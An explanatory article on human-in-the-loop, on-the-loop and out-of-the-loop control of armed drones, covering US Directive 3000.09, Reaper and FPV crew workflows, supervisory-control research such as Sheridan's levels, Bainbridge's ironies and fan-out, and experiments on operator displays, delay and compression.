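# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of drones and other autonomous platforms

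## What the loop is and how an operator controls a drone

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of dividing the work of an attack between a person and a machine. The machine, or platform, may be an aircraft, a boat, a ground robot or a fixed gun. The operator is the person at its controls or display, who may control it by hand, approve the attacks it proposes, or watch it act and step in to stop it. The best-known platforms are drones, which are aircraft with no crew on board. A speaker in the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Wings & Things Guest Lecture Series* explained that the term "unmanned aircraft system" includes the personnel who run the system as well as the aircraft and its ground control stations.

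### The steps of an attack

An engagement is one use of force against one target or group of targets. US forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It helps to divide the work a little more finely. Suppose a drone searches a road behind a front line for military trucks. Somebody or something must find a vehicle, perhaps as a warm shape on an infrared picture, and identify it as a military truck and not a farmer's lorry. The camera must track it so that the later steps concern the same vehicle. Selecting means picking out this truck as the target, and deciding means settling whether to attack it now, with this weapon, given who else is on the road. After the strike, somebody has to assess the result, which may start the search again.

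That return to the start is one reason people speak of a loop. Engineers use the word for any control circuit in which a result feeds back into the next command, and air forces also know it from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a long-range plan for the service's drones, predicted that the aircraft would shorten this cycle and that later drones would perceive a situation and act on it with little or no human input.

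A person can take part in some steps and not in others, so "in the loop" means little unless the step is named. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British training card on military AI ethics, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot picks out a radar track, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out an intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, but nobody is in the loop for the missile's final search.

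"Loop" can also refer to different levels of command. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) separates tactical loops, which concern a particular weapon, from operational loops, in which a commander approves a mission and sends forces out. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, describes a hypothetical missile whose software looks for an aircraft to hit after launch, when nobody can overrule it. He argues that humans still exercised judgment, because a commander authorised the force and an operator fired, although nobody approved that particular aircraft as a target. Horowitz would drop the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop because they suggest continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles lack.

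His complaint about loose usage is fair, but his substitute, human judgment before the use of force, covers both a crew that watches one truck for an hour and a commander who releases a drone to look for trucks. The loop terms can distinguish these cases if they always refer to the same two steps, selecting the target and deciding to attack it.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot attack until a person chooses the target or approves the attack. A human is *on the loop* when the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. If the operator does nothing, a system with a human on the loop can still attack, while one with a human in the loop cannot.

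The phrase "on the loop", as applied to drones, goes back to US Air Force planning. In the 2009 plan, the Air Force assumed that robust command links would make supervisory control possible, meaning that a person sets goals and monitors a machine that carries out the task itself. It called this "man on the loop". The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* (2014), but by then critics of autonomous weapons had picked up the phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, quoted the Air Force's prediction that humans would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It then defined all three terms much as above, and presented the division as one that people often made already.

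Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if no human could intervene, or if a human nominally could but the supervision was too limited to matter. The concern about limited supervision came from guns and missiles that shoot down incoming munitions. The military writer Peter Singer wrote that an operator has half a second to override the C-RAM, a US gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. With so little time, an operator who is formally on the loop is in practice nearly out of it.

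Usage has not settled since. The British card adds people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the revised text describes "in the loop" systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and contrasts them with future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. A drone that finds the truck, proposes an attack and waits for approval fits neither description well, because the machine initiates the action but cannot proceed without a person. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, which requires only a human command, the operator is in the loop.

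### The three classes in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense does not use the loop terms in its rules on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It deliberately left out the phrase "in the loop" and set the standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive replaced a version of November 2012, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) interpreted as recognising a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" when lethal force was at stake. Horowitz calls that requirement a myth.

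The directive defines three classes of weapon system. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system designed to let an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide itself in the final approach to the target.

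Semi-autonomous corresponds roughly to in the loop, and operator-supervised to on the loop. No class covers only out-of-the-loop weapons, because "autonomous" also includes supervised ones, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. A Pentagon official and a campaigner can therefore mean different machines by "autonomous weapon". Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Harpy already met the Pentagon's definition.

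The match is also rough because the loop terms depend on whether a person must act before an attack or can still stop it, while the directive's classes depend on who selected the target. A missile that an operator aims at the truck and cannot call back is semi-autonomous, because a person picked the truck. The Department of Defense also counts missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. These missiles qualify because of the crew's tactics, since the seeker would home in on another vehicle just as readily.

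Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, except for a few defensive and non-lethal uses. The phrase "specific target group" makes the boundary between the two less clear. The department defines such a group as a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class or type, such as a model of tank. An operator may therefore select a convoy of five trucks and let the drone pick which truck to hit, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

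A problem arises when the group scatters. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation which reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The operator selected that formation, but software that recognises tanks by their appearance can establish only that a vehicle is a tank of a certain type. It has no obvious way to tell whether the tank belonged to the formation. In practice the drones would be attacking a type of target within an area, which the definition was meant to exclude.

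The directive does contain a partial answer elsewhere. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area consistent with the operator's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. That would stop a swarm from roaming for hours on the strength of an old selection. It does not fix how many minutes, or how many kilometres, a selection stays good for, and if the enemy is jamming the radio link the swarm cannot ask. (A White House memorandum of 2026 ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.)

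### A Reaper crew at work

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large propeller-driven US drone that carries guided missiles and bombs and can stay in the air for many hours. Two people control it from a ground station, often in the United States while the aircraft flies over another continent. The pilot flies it and releases the weapons, while the sensor operator in the next seat aims the cameras and the laser. A separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link. After take-off, they hand the aircraft to the mission crew, who control it by satellite. The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations.

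The work against the truck goes roughly as follows. A camera turret under the aircraft's nose films the road. The aircraft compresses the video and transmits it to a satellite, which relays it to a ground terminal, and cables carry it to the crew. Commands travel the same route in reverse. The round trip takes a second or two, so the sensor operator steers the camera using a slightly old picture. Intelligence analysts at other bases watch the same video and type their interpretations into a chat window. Commanders also watch, in an operations centre or alongside troops on the ground.

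Once the analysts and the crew agree that the vehicle is a military truck, the sensor operator keeps it in the centre of the picture. Someone with authority to approve the attack, usually outside the ground station, weighs the identification and the risk to bystanders, then clears the crew to fire. The pilot releases a missile. The sensor operator holds the laser on the truck, and the missile homes on the reflected light. From long range, the missile may take half a minute to arrive. If a bystander walks into view in that time, the crew can still steer the missile on to empty ground by moving the laser spot. Afterwards the aircraft circles while the crew and the analysts look for damage and casualties.

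Every step involves a human, but usually different people carry out different steps. The pilot who pulls the trigger may not have identified the truck or decided to attack it.

All of this depends on the satellite link, which the Air Force conceded in 2009 could never be fully guaranteed. If the link drops, a Reaper flies a route the crew loaded beforehand until the link returns, or it heads home. It does not choose and attack targets while the link is down.

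### An FPV pilot at work

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is much smaller and cheaper. It is usually a four-rotor aircraft that carries an explosive charge into the target and is destroyed in the explosion. The pilot sits in a shelter some kilometres from the target and wears goggles that show video from the drone's forward camera. One radio link carries commands to the drone and another carries video back, with a delay of a small fraction of a second. A second crew member often flies a spotter drone, which hovers higher up and has a wider, steadier view.

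The spotter drone usually finds the truck first. Its operator guides the pilot towards the road, because the pilot's goggles show only what is ahead of the attack drone. A commander watching the spotter's video may give the order to attack. The pilot then picks out the truck, lines up and dives. The goggles go blank on impact, so the crew depends on the spotter drone to learn what the charge hit.

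The radio link is most vulnerable in the last few hundred metres of the flight. As the drone drops behind trees or a rise in the ground, the signal fades and the picture breaks up, just when the pilot needs it most. An enemy jammer can block the signal even earlier. Some crews relay the signal through another drone. Others fly drones that unspool a thin optical fibre, which carries a clear picture and is immune to radio jamming but can snag or snap. Another solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks the target on the screen and onboard software steers the final dive, whether or not the link holds.

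Small changes of this sort can move a drone from one policy category to another. The Department of Defense directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser- and wire-guided ones. A fibre-optic FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way into the truck closely resembles a wire-guided missile. With terminal guidance added, the same drone seems to fall into the semi-autonomous class.

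### What reaches the operator

Neither crew sees the road directly. Each works through a *modulated sensory interface*, which selects, filters, delays, replaces or adds to what the operator sees, hears or feels of the platform's surroundings. The Reaper's camera selects a narrow patch of ground, compression filters out fine detail, and the satellite link delays the picture. An infrared sensor replaces colour with heat, and software adds coordinates, crosshairs and sometimes labels. The crew normally hears no sound from the road. Engineers choose some of these changes, and others result from limited budgets. In 2009 the Air Force put the price of commercial satellite capacity at about $40,000 per megahertz a year, or some $25 million a year for 50 Predator and Reaper patrols. The Department of Defense's interface requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons concern the operator's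 view of the machine more than the view of a target such as the truck. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

### One truck, three arrangements

The same weapon can operate under different levels of human control. The operator of the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can handle. Human Rights Watch reported that South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot needed a human command to fire but also had an automatic mode. More recently, according to Just Security, the company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", while its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each attack.

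An imaginary drone has a camera, target-recognition software, an explosive charge and a radio link. It flies to the same road three times.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Software marks the truck; the operator checks the picture | Software marks and classifies the truck; the operator can check if time allows | Software marks and classifies the truck |
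| Track | Software | Software | Software |
| Select and decide | The operator approves an attack on this truck | Software chooses the truck; the operator can cancel | Software chooses the truck, within limits that people set before launch |
| Strike | The drone dives after approval | The drone dives unless the operator cancels | The drone dives |
| Assess | The operator, with a spotter drone | The operator, with a spotter drone | Anyone who later looks at the site |

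With a human in the loop, the effect of losing the link depends on when it fails. If it fails before the operator approves the attack, the drone has no permission to strike and the truck drives on. If it fails after approval, a drone without terminal guidance will probably miss or crash, while a drone with terminal guidance continues towards the truck. In that case, the operator has still chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight path even after losing the pilot's signal.

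The link matters more when the human is on the loop, because the operator can intervene only by sending a command in time. Suppose the software waits five seconds between choosing the truck and diving. If the picture takes one second to arrive and the cancel command takes one second to travel back, the operator has three seconds to notice the choice, judge it and press the button. If the link fails completely, the drone follows a rule that its designers wrote long before. If that rule is to attack unless a cancel command arrives, enemy jamming can take the human out of the loop without a commander's decision. Such a rule would also fit poorly with the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, under which operators must be able to end an engagement even when the weapon fails; the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A drone that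 breaks off whenever the link drops preserves the operator's veto, but it also lets anyone with a strong enough jammer protect the truck.

When the human is out of the loop, losing the link does not affect whether the drone attacks the truck. Any control people have comes before launch, when they set the area, the period and the kind of vehicle to attack. If the truck turns out to be carrying prisoners, or its driver stops and surrenders, someone watching through a spotter drone may see this clearly but cannot call off the attack.

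## What models of supervision predict

An operator with the right to stop a drone still needs the time, attention and knowledge to do it. Engineers and psychologists have modelled these limits since the 1970s, mostly for underwater robots, chemical plants and cockpits. Some models are scales that describe how work is divided between the operator and the machine, and others are formulas that estimate how much one person can handle.

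### Levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control the sensors and mechanical arms of remote submersibles. The scale divides the work between person and computer into ten levels. At level one the person does everything. Over the next few levels the computer moves from listing options to recommending one. At level five it acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person stops it. From level seven upwards it acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person.

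The border between "in the loop" and "on the loop" therefore lies between levels five and six. In the scale's original wording, the computer at level six informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) reworded level six to give the person only a restricted time to veto.

In the 2000 article, Parasuraman and colleagues also gave up the idea that one number could describe a whole system. They separated four functions, each with its own range from manual to automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A drone that looks for trucks might search and classify automatically, wait for a person's decision, and then dive automatically. Its operator controls the decision but has little control over the information used to make it. If the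 software shows a close-up of the truck and leaves out the ambulance behind it, the operator may approve an attack they would have rejected with a wider view.

Both scales rank levels of control but don't measure how far apart the levels are. Moving from level five to level six may change very little if the person has an hour to respond, but a great deal if they have five seconds.

### Sharkey's levels for weapons

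Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this research to weapons. In his chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016), he recast "autonomy" and "semi-autonomy" as levels of supervisory control, partly to make it clearer who is responsible for an attack. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he judged each level for the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

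| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal | In |
| 2 | Software lists targets; a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | In |
| 3 | Software selects a target; a person must approve | Unacceptable | In |
| 4 | Software selects a target; a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | On |
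| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Out |

Sharkey's reasons come from the psychology of fast and slow thinking. When people think quickly and automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes, favour whatever somebody has just suggested and ignore missing evidence. An observer who expects fighters may mistake rakes being loaded on to a truck for rifles, and one who misses the wolf among a man's goats may think his gunfire is hostile. Slow, deliberate thinking can correct these mistakes, but stress and hurry disrupt it. Sharkey rejects approval because people tend to accept a single suggestion quickly, and he cites an experiment in which operators of a missile-planning display became less accurate when the computer was wrong. He also objects to the veto on legal grounds, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which he thinks undermines the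 presumptions that protect civilians.

Under Sharkey's levels, a person who picks from a list may have enough control, while a person who approves one proposal never does. This is odd, because someone with ten minutes and a clear view of one truck can deliberate better than someone with ten seconds and a list of twelve. Sharkey's five conditions for meaningful control handle this better. The person should have full awareness of the target area, be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part, have enough time to deliberate, and have a way to abort quickly. These conditions are strict. Hardly any crew watching a road through a camera with a narrow view has full awareness of the area, and a missile that nobody can recall fails the last condition even if a person chose the target carefully.

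Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept the five levels, slightly modified, but proposed "if-then" rules that vary the required level with the circumstances. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part sets the kind of shared control that the law should require. Such a rule might require only a human veto for a gun that defends a ship on the open sea, but a human choice of target for a drone over a town. This is more practical than one rule for all weapons, though it creates a difficulty when the circumstances change mid-mission, for example when a drone follows a truck from an empty road into a town.

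### Bainbridge's ironies

A scale can assign a person a task they are unable to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Plant designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. She argued that this makes the operator's remaining work harder and takes away the practice needed to do it.

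An experienced operator who only monitors gradually loses the fine timing of manual control, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to develop one. An operator who must take over at once has to act on minimal information.

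Monitoring is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can help, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

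Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the human monitor has "an impossible task", because a person cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them. Designers install the computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, so the monitor can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgment was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree.

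An operator on the loop has much the same job. The software classifies vehicles correctly for hours, then picks a wrong one, and the operator has seconds to work out what it has done. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with "very little to do". Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The same problem could stay hidden for a few years if the first supervisors are FPV pilots who have flown hundreds of attacks by hand.

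Bainbridge's argument is weaker where the operator has information that the software lacks. Software may recognise a military truck at a distance better than any person, yet have no information about the prisoners inside. An operator who has heard about the prisoners over the radio does not need to check the classification, only to stop the attack in time. The task comes closest to impossible when the operator has only the same picture as the software. Bainbridge also explains why supervision fails without estimating how many errors a supervisor would miss.

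Bainbridge's suggested remedies included regular manual practice or simulator training, machines that fail obviously, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. The last remedy is awkward for weapons, because armed forces often buy automation for its speed. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

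### How many drones one person can run

Bainbridge's operator usually watched one plant. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can run. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level.

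**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose each drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. While one drone searches, the operator has just enough time to attend to four others (60 ÷ 15 = 4), so one operator can supervise five drones in total.

Five drones take up all 75 seconds of every cycle, leaving no slack in this schedule. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep this operator busy for 80% of the cycle and three for 60%, so a planner who applied the 70% limit would assign three.

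The formula also works only if the drones need help one at a time and the operator always notices. In practice, two drones may need help together, so that one has to wait in a queue. Or a drone may need help while the operator is looking elsewhere. Cummings and Mitchell add both waits to the interaction time:

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each drone in the example waits 5 seconds in a queue, the limit falls from five drones to four (60 ÷ 20 + 1). If it then waits another 10 seconds because the operator has not noticed the problem, the limit is three (60 ÷ 30 + 1).

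Cummings and Mitchell estimated these waits in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Lost awareness caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including all the waits lowered the predicted limit by between 36% and 67%, depending on the operator's software. The smallest fall was with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Most routine actions were automated, but people still failed to notice when a drone needed them. The exact percentages are unreliable because only three people used each version. Cummings and Mitchell also meant the revised formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

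A larger fleet can also make each interaction longer. The operator has to choose which drone to help, remember where it was and what it was doing, plan the next step and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich expected choosing a drone and recalling its situation to take more effort as the fleet grew. They suspected that recalling the situation would limit fan-out most, however capable the robots became. Estimating fan-out by dividing one fixed time by another leaves out this added effort.

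Neglect time also conflates how long the drone can work alone with how long the operator believes it can. An operator who distrusts the drones and checks each one every 30 seconds can run only three, even if each could safely work alone for 60. An operator who waits 90 seconds can schedule seven, but each will spend 30 seconds of every cycle needing help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the two times and reports a study in which the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. The more the operator misjudged the robot's ability, the further the team fell below its potential.

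Researchers still use the simpler formula to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, calculated that a drone would need attention about every 263 seconds and that one pilot could run about ten. It then tested fleets of five, ten and 15. The pilots launched recharged drones, replanned inspection routes and took manual control after collision warnings or loss of GPS. They did not have to judge whether a person or vehicle was a lawful target, so the figure of ten does not automatically apply to armed drones.

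Fan-out can give designers of armed drones the wrong incentive. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a designer can increase neglect time just by making a robot slower. A designer of armed drones could increase it by having them attack doubtful targets without asking the operator. One person could then run more drones while judging fewer of their attacks. Fan-out would not reflect this loss of oversight, because it estimates how many machines an operator can keep working, not how many attacks the operator can check.

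### A ten-second window

A time budget gives a rough answer to the second question. For example, the software on several drones might choose targets by itself and wait 10 seconds before each strike. The video delay takes 2 of those seconds and the stop command takes 1, which leaves the operator 7. An operator who needs 6 seconds to judge a target has time to check only one.

If two drones choose targets at the same moment, checking both would take 12 seconds. The operator can check only one, and must either let the other attack go ahead or stop it without knowing whether its target was right. In general, the number of attacks an operator can check is the window minus both delays, divided by the time needed to judge one attack and rounded down.

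In this example, a brief lapse in the operator's attention matters more than the link delay. Without the delay, the operator would have the full 10 seconds, which is still enough for only one check. Extending the window to 15 seconds would allow two. But if the operator takes 2 seconds to notice that a drone has chosen a target, the whole sequence takes 11 seconds, and the original window is too short for even one check.

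The calculation treats judging time as fixed, whereas a real operator might recognise a tank in 2 seconds and still be unsure about a van after 20. It also assumes that delay only adds time, although a delayed picture can make a scene harder to judge. It cannot show whether 6 seconds is enough to judge well, and by Sharkey's standard a 6-second look would hardly count as deliberation.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

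When time runs out, an unchecked attack stops if it needs approval and goes ahead if the operator has only a veto.

Suppose the software proposes 100 attacks, 90 correct and 10 wrong, where a wrong attack is one that a well-informed operator would reject. The operator has time to check 50. If the errors are spread evenly, those 50 include 45 correct attacks and 5 wrong ones. If the operator approves every correct attack and catches 60% of the wrong ones, 3 wrong attacks are stopped and 2 go ahead. The unchecked 50 have the same mix, and whether they go ahead depends on the system's default.

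| Arrangement | Correct attacks carried out | Wrong attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 90 | 10 |
| Operator must approve; unchecked attacks do not happen | 45 | 2 |
| Operator can veto; unchecked attacks go ahead | 90 | 7 |
| Operator must approve, and approves the unchecked half without looking | 90 | 7 |

Requiring approval prevents eight of the ten wrong attacks, but the operator's judgment stops only three of these. The delay stops the other five because time runs out, and it also stops 45 correct attacks.

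Which default is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from approval to a veto adds 45 correct attacks and 5 wrong ones, or nine to one. If one wrong attack does more harm than nine correct attacks do good, approval is better. Most people would probably give up nine correct attacks to avoid one wrong one if a drone might mistake a family's van for a military truck. A ship's crew under missile attack might not, because each missile they fail to shoot down could sink the ship. Cowen and Williams (2021) reach a similar position in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay partly about defence against very fast weapons. Unless there is almost no time to respond, they prefer "management by consent", in which the operator must agree, to "management by exception", in which the operator intervenes only to object.

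In the last row of the table, an operator who approves the unchecked half without looking gets exactly the same result as one with a veto. This is the most troubling row for anyone who relies on the phrase "in the loop". If the operator blindly approves only 20 of the 50 unchecked proposals, on average 63 correct attacks and 4 wrong ones go ahead. Approval is still legally or technically required, but it provides much less protection.

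The veto looks better if the operator can find the doubtful cases. Suppose the software flags uncertain targets, and all ten errors fall in the half that the operator checks. The operator then stops six and misses four under either arrangement, but 90 correct attacks go ahead with a veto and only 40 with approval. This advantage depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is wrong. It would not flag a decoy that it classified as a tank with high confidence.

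All these figures also depend on the assumption that the operator catches 60% of the errors under either default, however fast the proposals arrive. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this. If hurry or trust in the software reduced the rate to 20%, 4 of the ten wrong attacks would go ahead under approval and 9 under a veto.

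## Experiments on what operators see, hear and feel

The time an operator needs to judge a target depends heavily on the display. An operator may need only two seconds to judge a truck from a sharp, current picture, but may never be able to do so from a grainy one. Researchers have tested many of the ways an interface changes what operators perceive, mostly in simulators.

### The view through a straw

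Queisner (2017), in *Looking Through a Soda Straw*, contrasted official talk of drones' "surgical precision" with the crews' own comparison, which gave the article its title. Crews see the battlefield as if through a drinking straw because a camera has to trade width for detail:

**Width of ground in view = 2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle)**

Suppose the camera is 5 kilometres from the truck, pointed straight at it, and its view is 10 degrees wide. The picture covers an area about 875 metres wide. If it is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 46 centimetres, so a standing person is about one pixel across. Zooming in to 1 degree narrows the view to 87 metres and makes the same person about 11 pixels across. The operator may now see that the person is carrying something long. But only a hundredth of the original area is in view, and a child walking towards the truck from 60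 metres to one side is outside the picture.

In crews of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, the pilot could watch a wide picture while the sensor operator zoomed in. When the pilot spotted something outside the narrow view, the pilot had to describe where it was. Draper and Ruff, in *Multi-Sensory Displays and Visualization Techniques Supporting the Control of Unmanned Air Vehicles*, tested a quicker method at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The pilot clicked on the spot, and a line on the sensor operator's screen showed which way and how far to swing the camera. Each sensor operator completed 64 trials, some with the line, some with a compass drawn over the video, some with both and some with neither.

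The line cut the time to mark a target by almost 50% on average. For targets close to the starting view, it also made the camera's path about 40% more efficient. Crews talked less and had a lower mental workload. These are large gains for a simple change, but they came from a task in which the sensor operator had to find a spot the pilot already knew mattered, without deciding whether it was a lawful target.

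Another remedy surrounds the live video with computer-drawn terrain, so that a road appears to continue past the edge of the camera's picture. Ruff, Lefebvre and colleagues (2007) tested this design at the same laboratory in *'Picture-in-Picture' Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display*. They reported that participants took 60% less time on average to find and mark landmarks with the terrain switched on. The terrain helped most with the more "compressed" video, which here seems to mean video shrunk on the screen rather than data compression.

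Manufacturers took up the idea. Queisner describes a newer control station for the Predator and Reaper with six 24-inch touchscreens. The upper row shows a 120-degree model of the terrain, with the live video in a small frame in the middle. Crews had not yet used the station in combat when Queisner described it.

Such a display makes it much easier to work out where the camera is pointing. But the drawn part comes from stored data, which may include the road and the hills and omit a family that parked beside the truck five minutes ago. An operator who sees an empty field in the drawn part can't tell from it whether the field is empty now.

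### Labels that slip

To draw a label on live video, software calculates where a place with known coordinates should appear in the picture, using the aircraft's position, the camera's direction and the zoom setting. An error in any of these three inputs moves the label away from the place it marks.

Old data have the same effect. If the camera swings at 5 degrees a second and the software uses an angle that is 0.2 seconds out of date, the label will be 1 degree off. That is a tenth of the width of the wide picture in the example above and the full width of the narrow one. Labels are therefore least reliable when the operator has zoomed in to inspect a target and the camera is still moving.

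Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2006) varied how often the data behind the labels were updated while participants steered and zoomed a camera to find targets. Their results suggested that the overlay helped participants work faster, with less workload and better awareness of the situation. Ruff and colleagues deliberately shifted the labels and found that the misalignment mattered less when synthetic terrain surrounded the video, presumably because participants had other ways to find their bearings. Their labels were virtual flags on fixed landmarks. On a road, a label meant for a truck could end up on the vehicle behind it if it slipped by a few metres.

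### Infrared and compression

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation from surfaces and converts it into shades of grey. In the usual "white-hot" setting, warmer things look brighter. A person stands out against cold ground at night, and so does the bonnet of a truck that has just stopped. On a hot afternoon, the ground may be about as warm as skin, which makes a person hard to pick out. The image doesn't show colour, so a red emblem on a white roof may be invisible if both paints give off similar amounts of radiation. Ordinary window glass blocks most thermal radiation, so passengers in a closed cab are hard or impossible to see.

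The Reaper's camera turret also contains a daylight camera and a light amplifier, so its crew can compare pictures. A small FPV drone may carry only one camera.

Compression changes the picture in a different way, by removing detail. Uncompressed colour video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at 30 frames a second, needs about 1.5 billion bits a second. If the link carries 5 million, the software has to shrink the video by a factor of about 300. It typically sends a complete picture at intervals and, in between, describes only how blocks of the picture have moved or changed. To save space, it discards faint detail first. It may lose a dark stick, two or three pixels wide, against dark clothing, and the operator might need that detail to tell a shepherd from a man with a rifle.

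When the link loses data, blocks of the image may freeze or smear until the next complete frame arrives, so a person who seems to be standing still may have walked off. Training can teach operators to recognise such faults but cannot restore the missing detail. Official inquiries have traced some mistaken attacks partly to misread video.

### How much delay is too much

Published delay figures often cover different parts of the loop. Model Aviation's *Digital FPV is here* puts the best-case video delay of one digital FPV system at roughly 25 to 35 milliseconds. *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), reports that in a crewed F/A-18 fighter, less than 100 milliseconds pass between the pilot moving the controls and perceiving the result. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a one-way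 satellite link delay of 250 to 1,000 milliseconds, or 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for the round trip.

Speech can be delayed too. For a NASA study of remote pilots talking to air traffic controllers, Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) used estimated one-way delays of 900 milliseconds for an ordinary satellite link and 2,000 for a long one. The US limit at the time was 390 milliseconds.

For steering, only the sum of the video delay and the command delay matters. An operator who sees a one-second-old picture and whose commands arrive immediately has the same difficulty as one who sees a current picture and whose commands take a second to arrive, because each delay adds a second between the scene and the response to it. A truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres in that time, about a sixth of the width of the zoomed-in picture.

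Delay also encourages overcorrection. The operator pushes the stick, sees nothing happen, pushes further, and then sees both corrections take effect. An operator driving a ground robot can move a little, stop and wait for the picture to catch up, but one landing an aeroplane cannot stop and wait just before touchdown.

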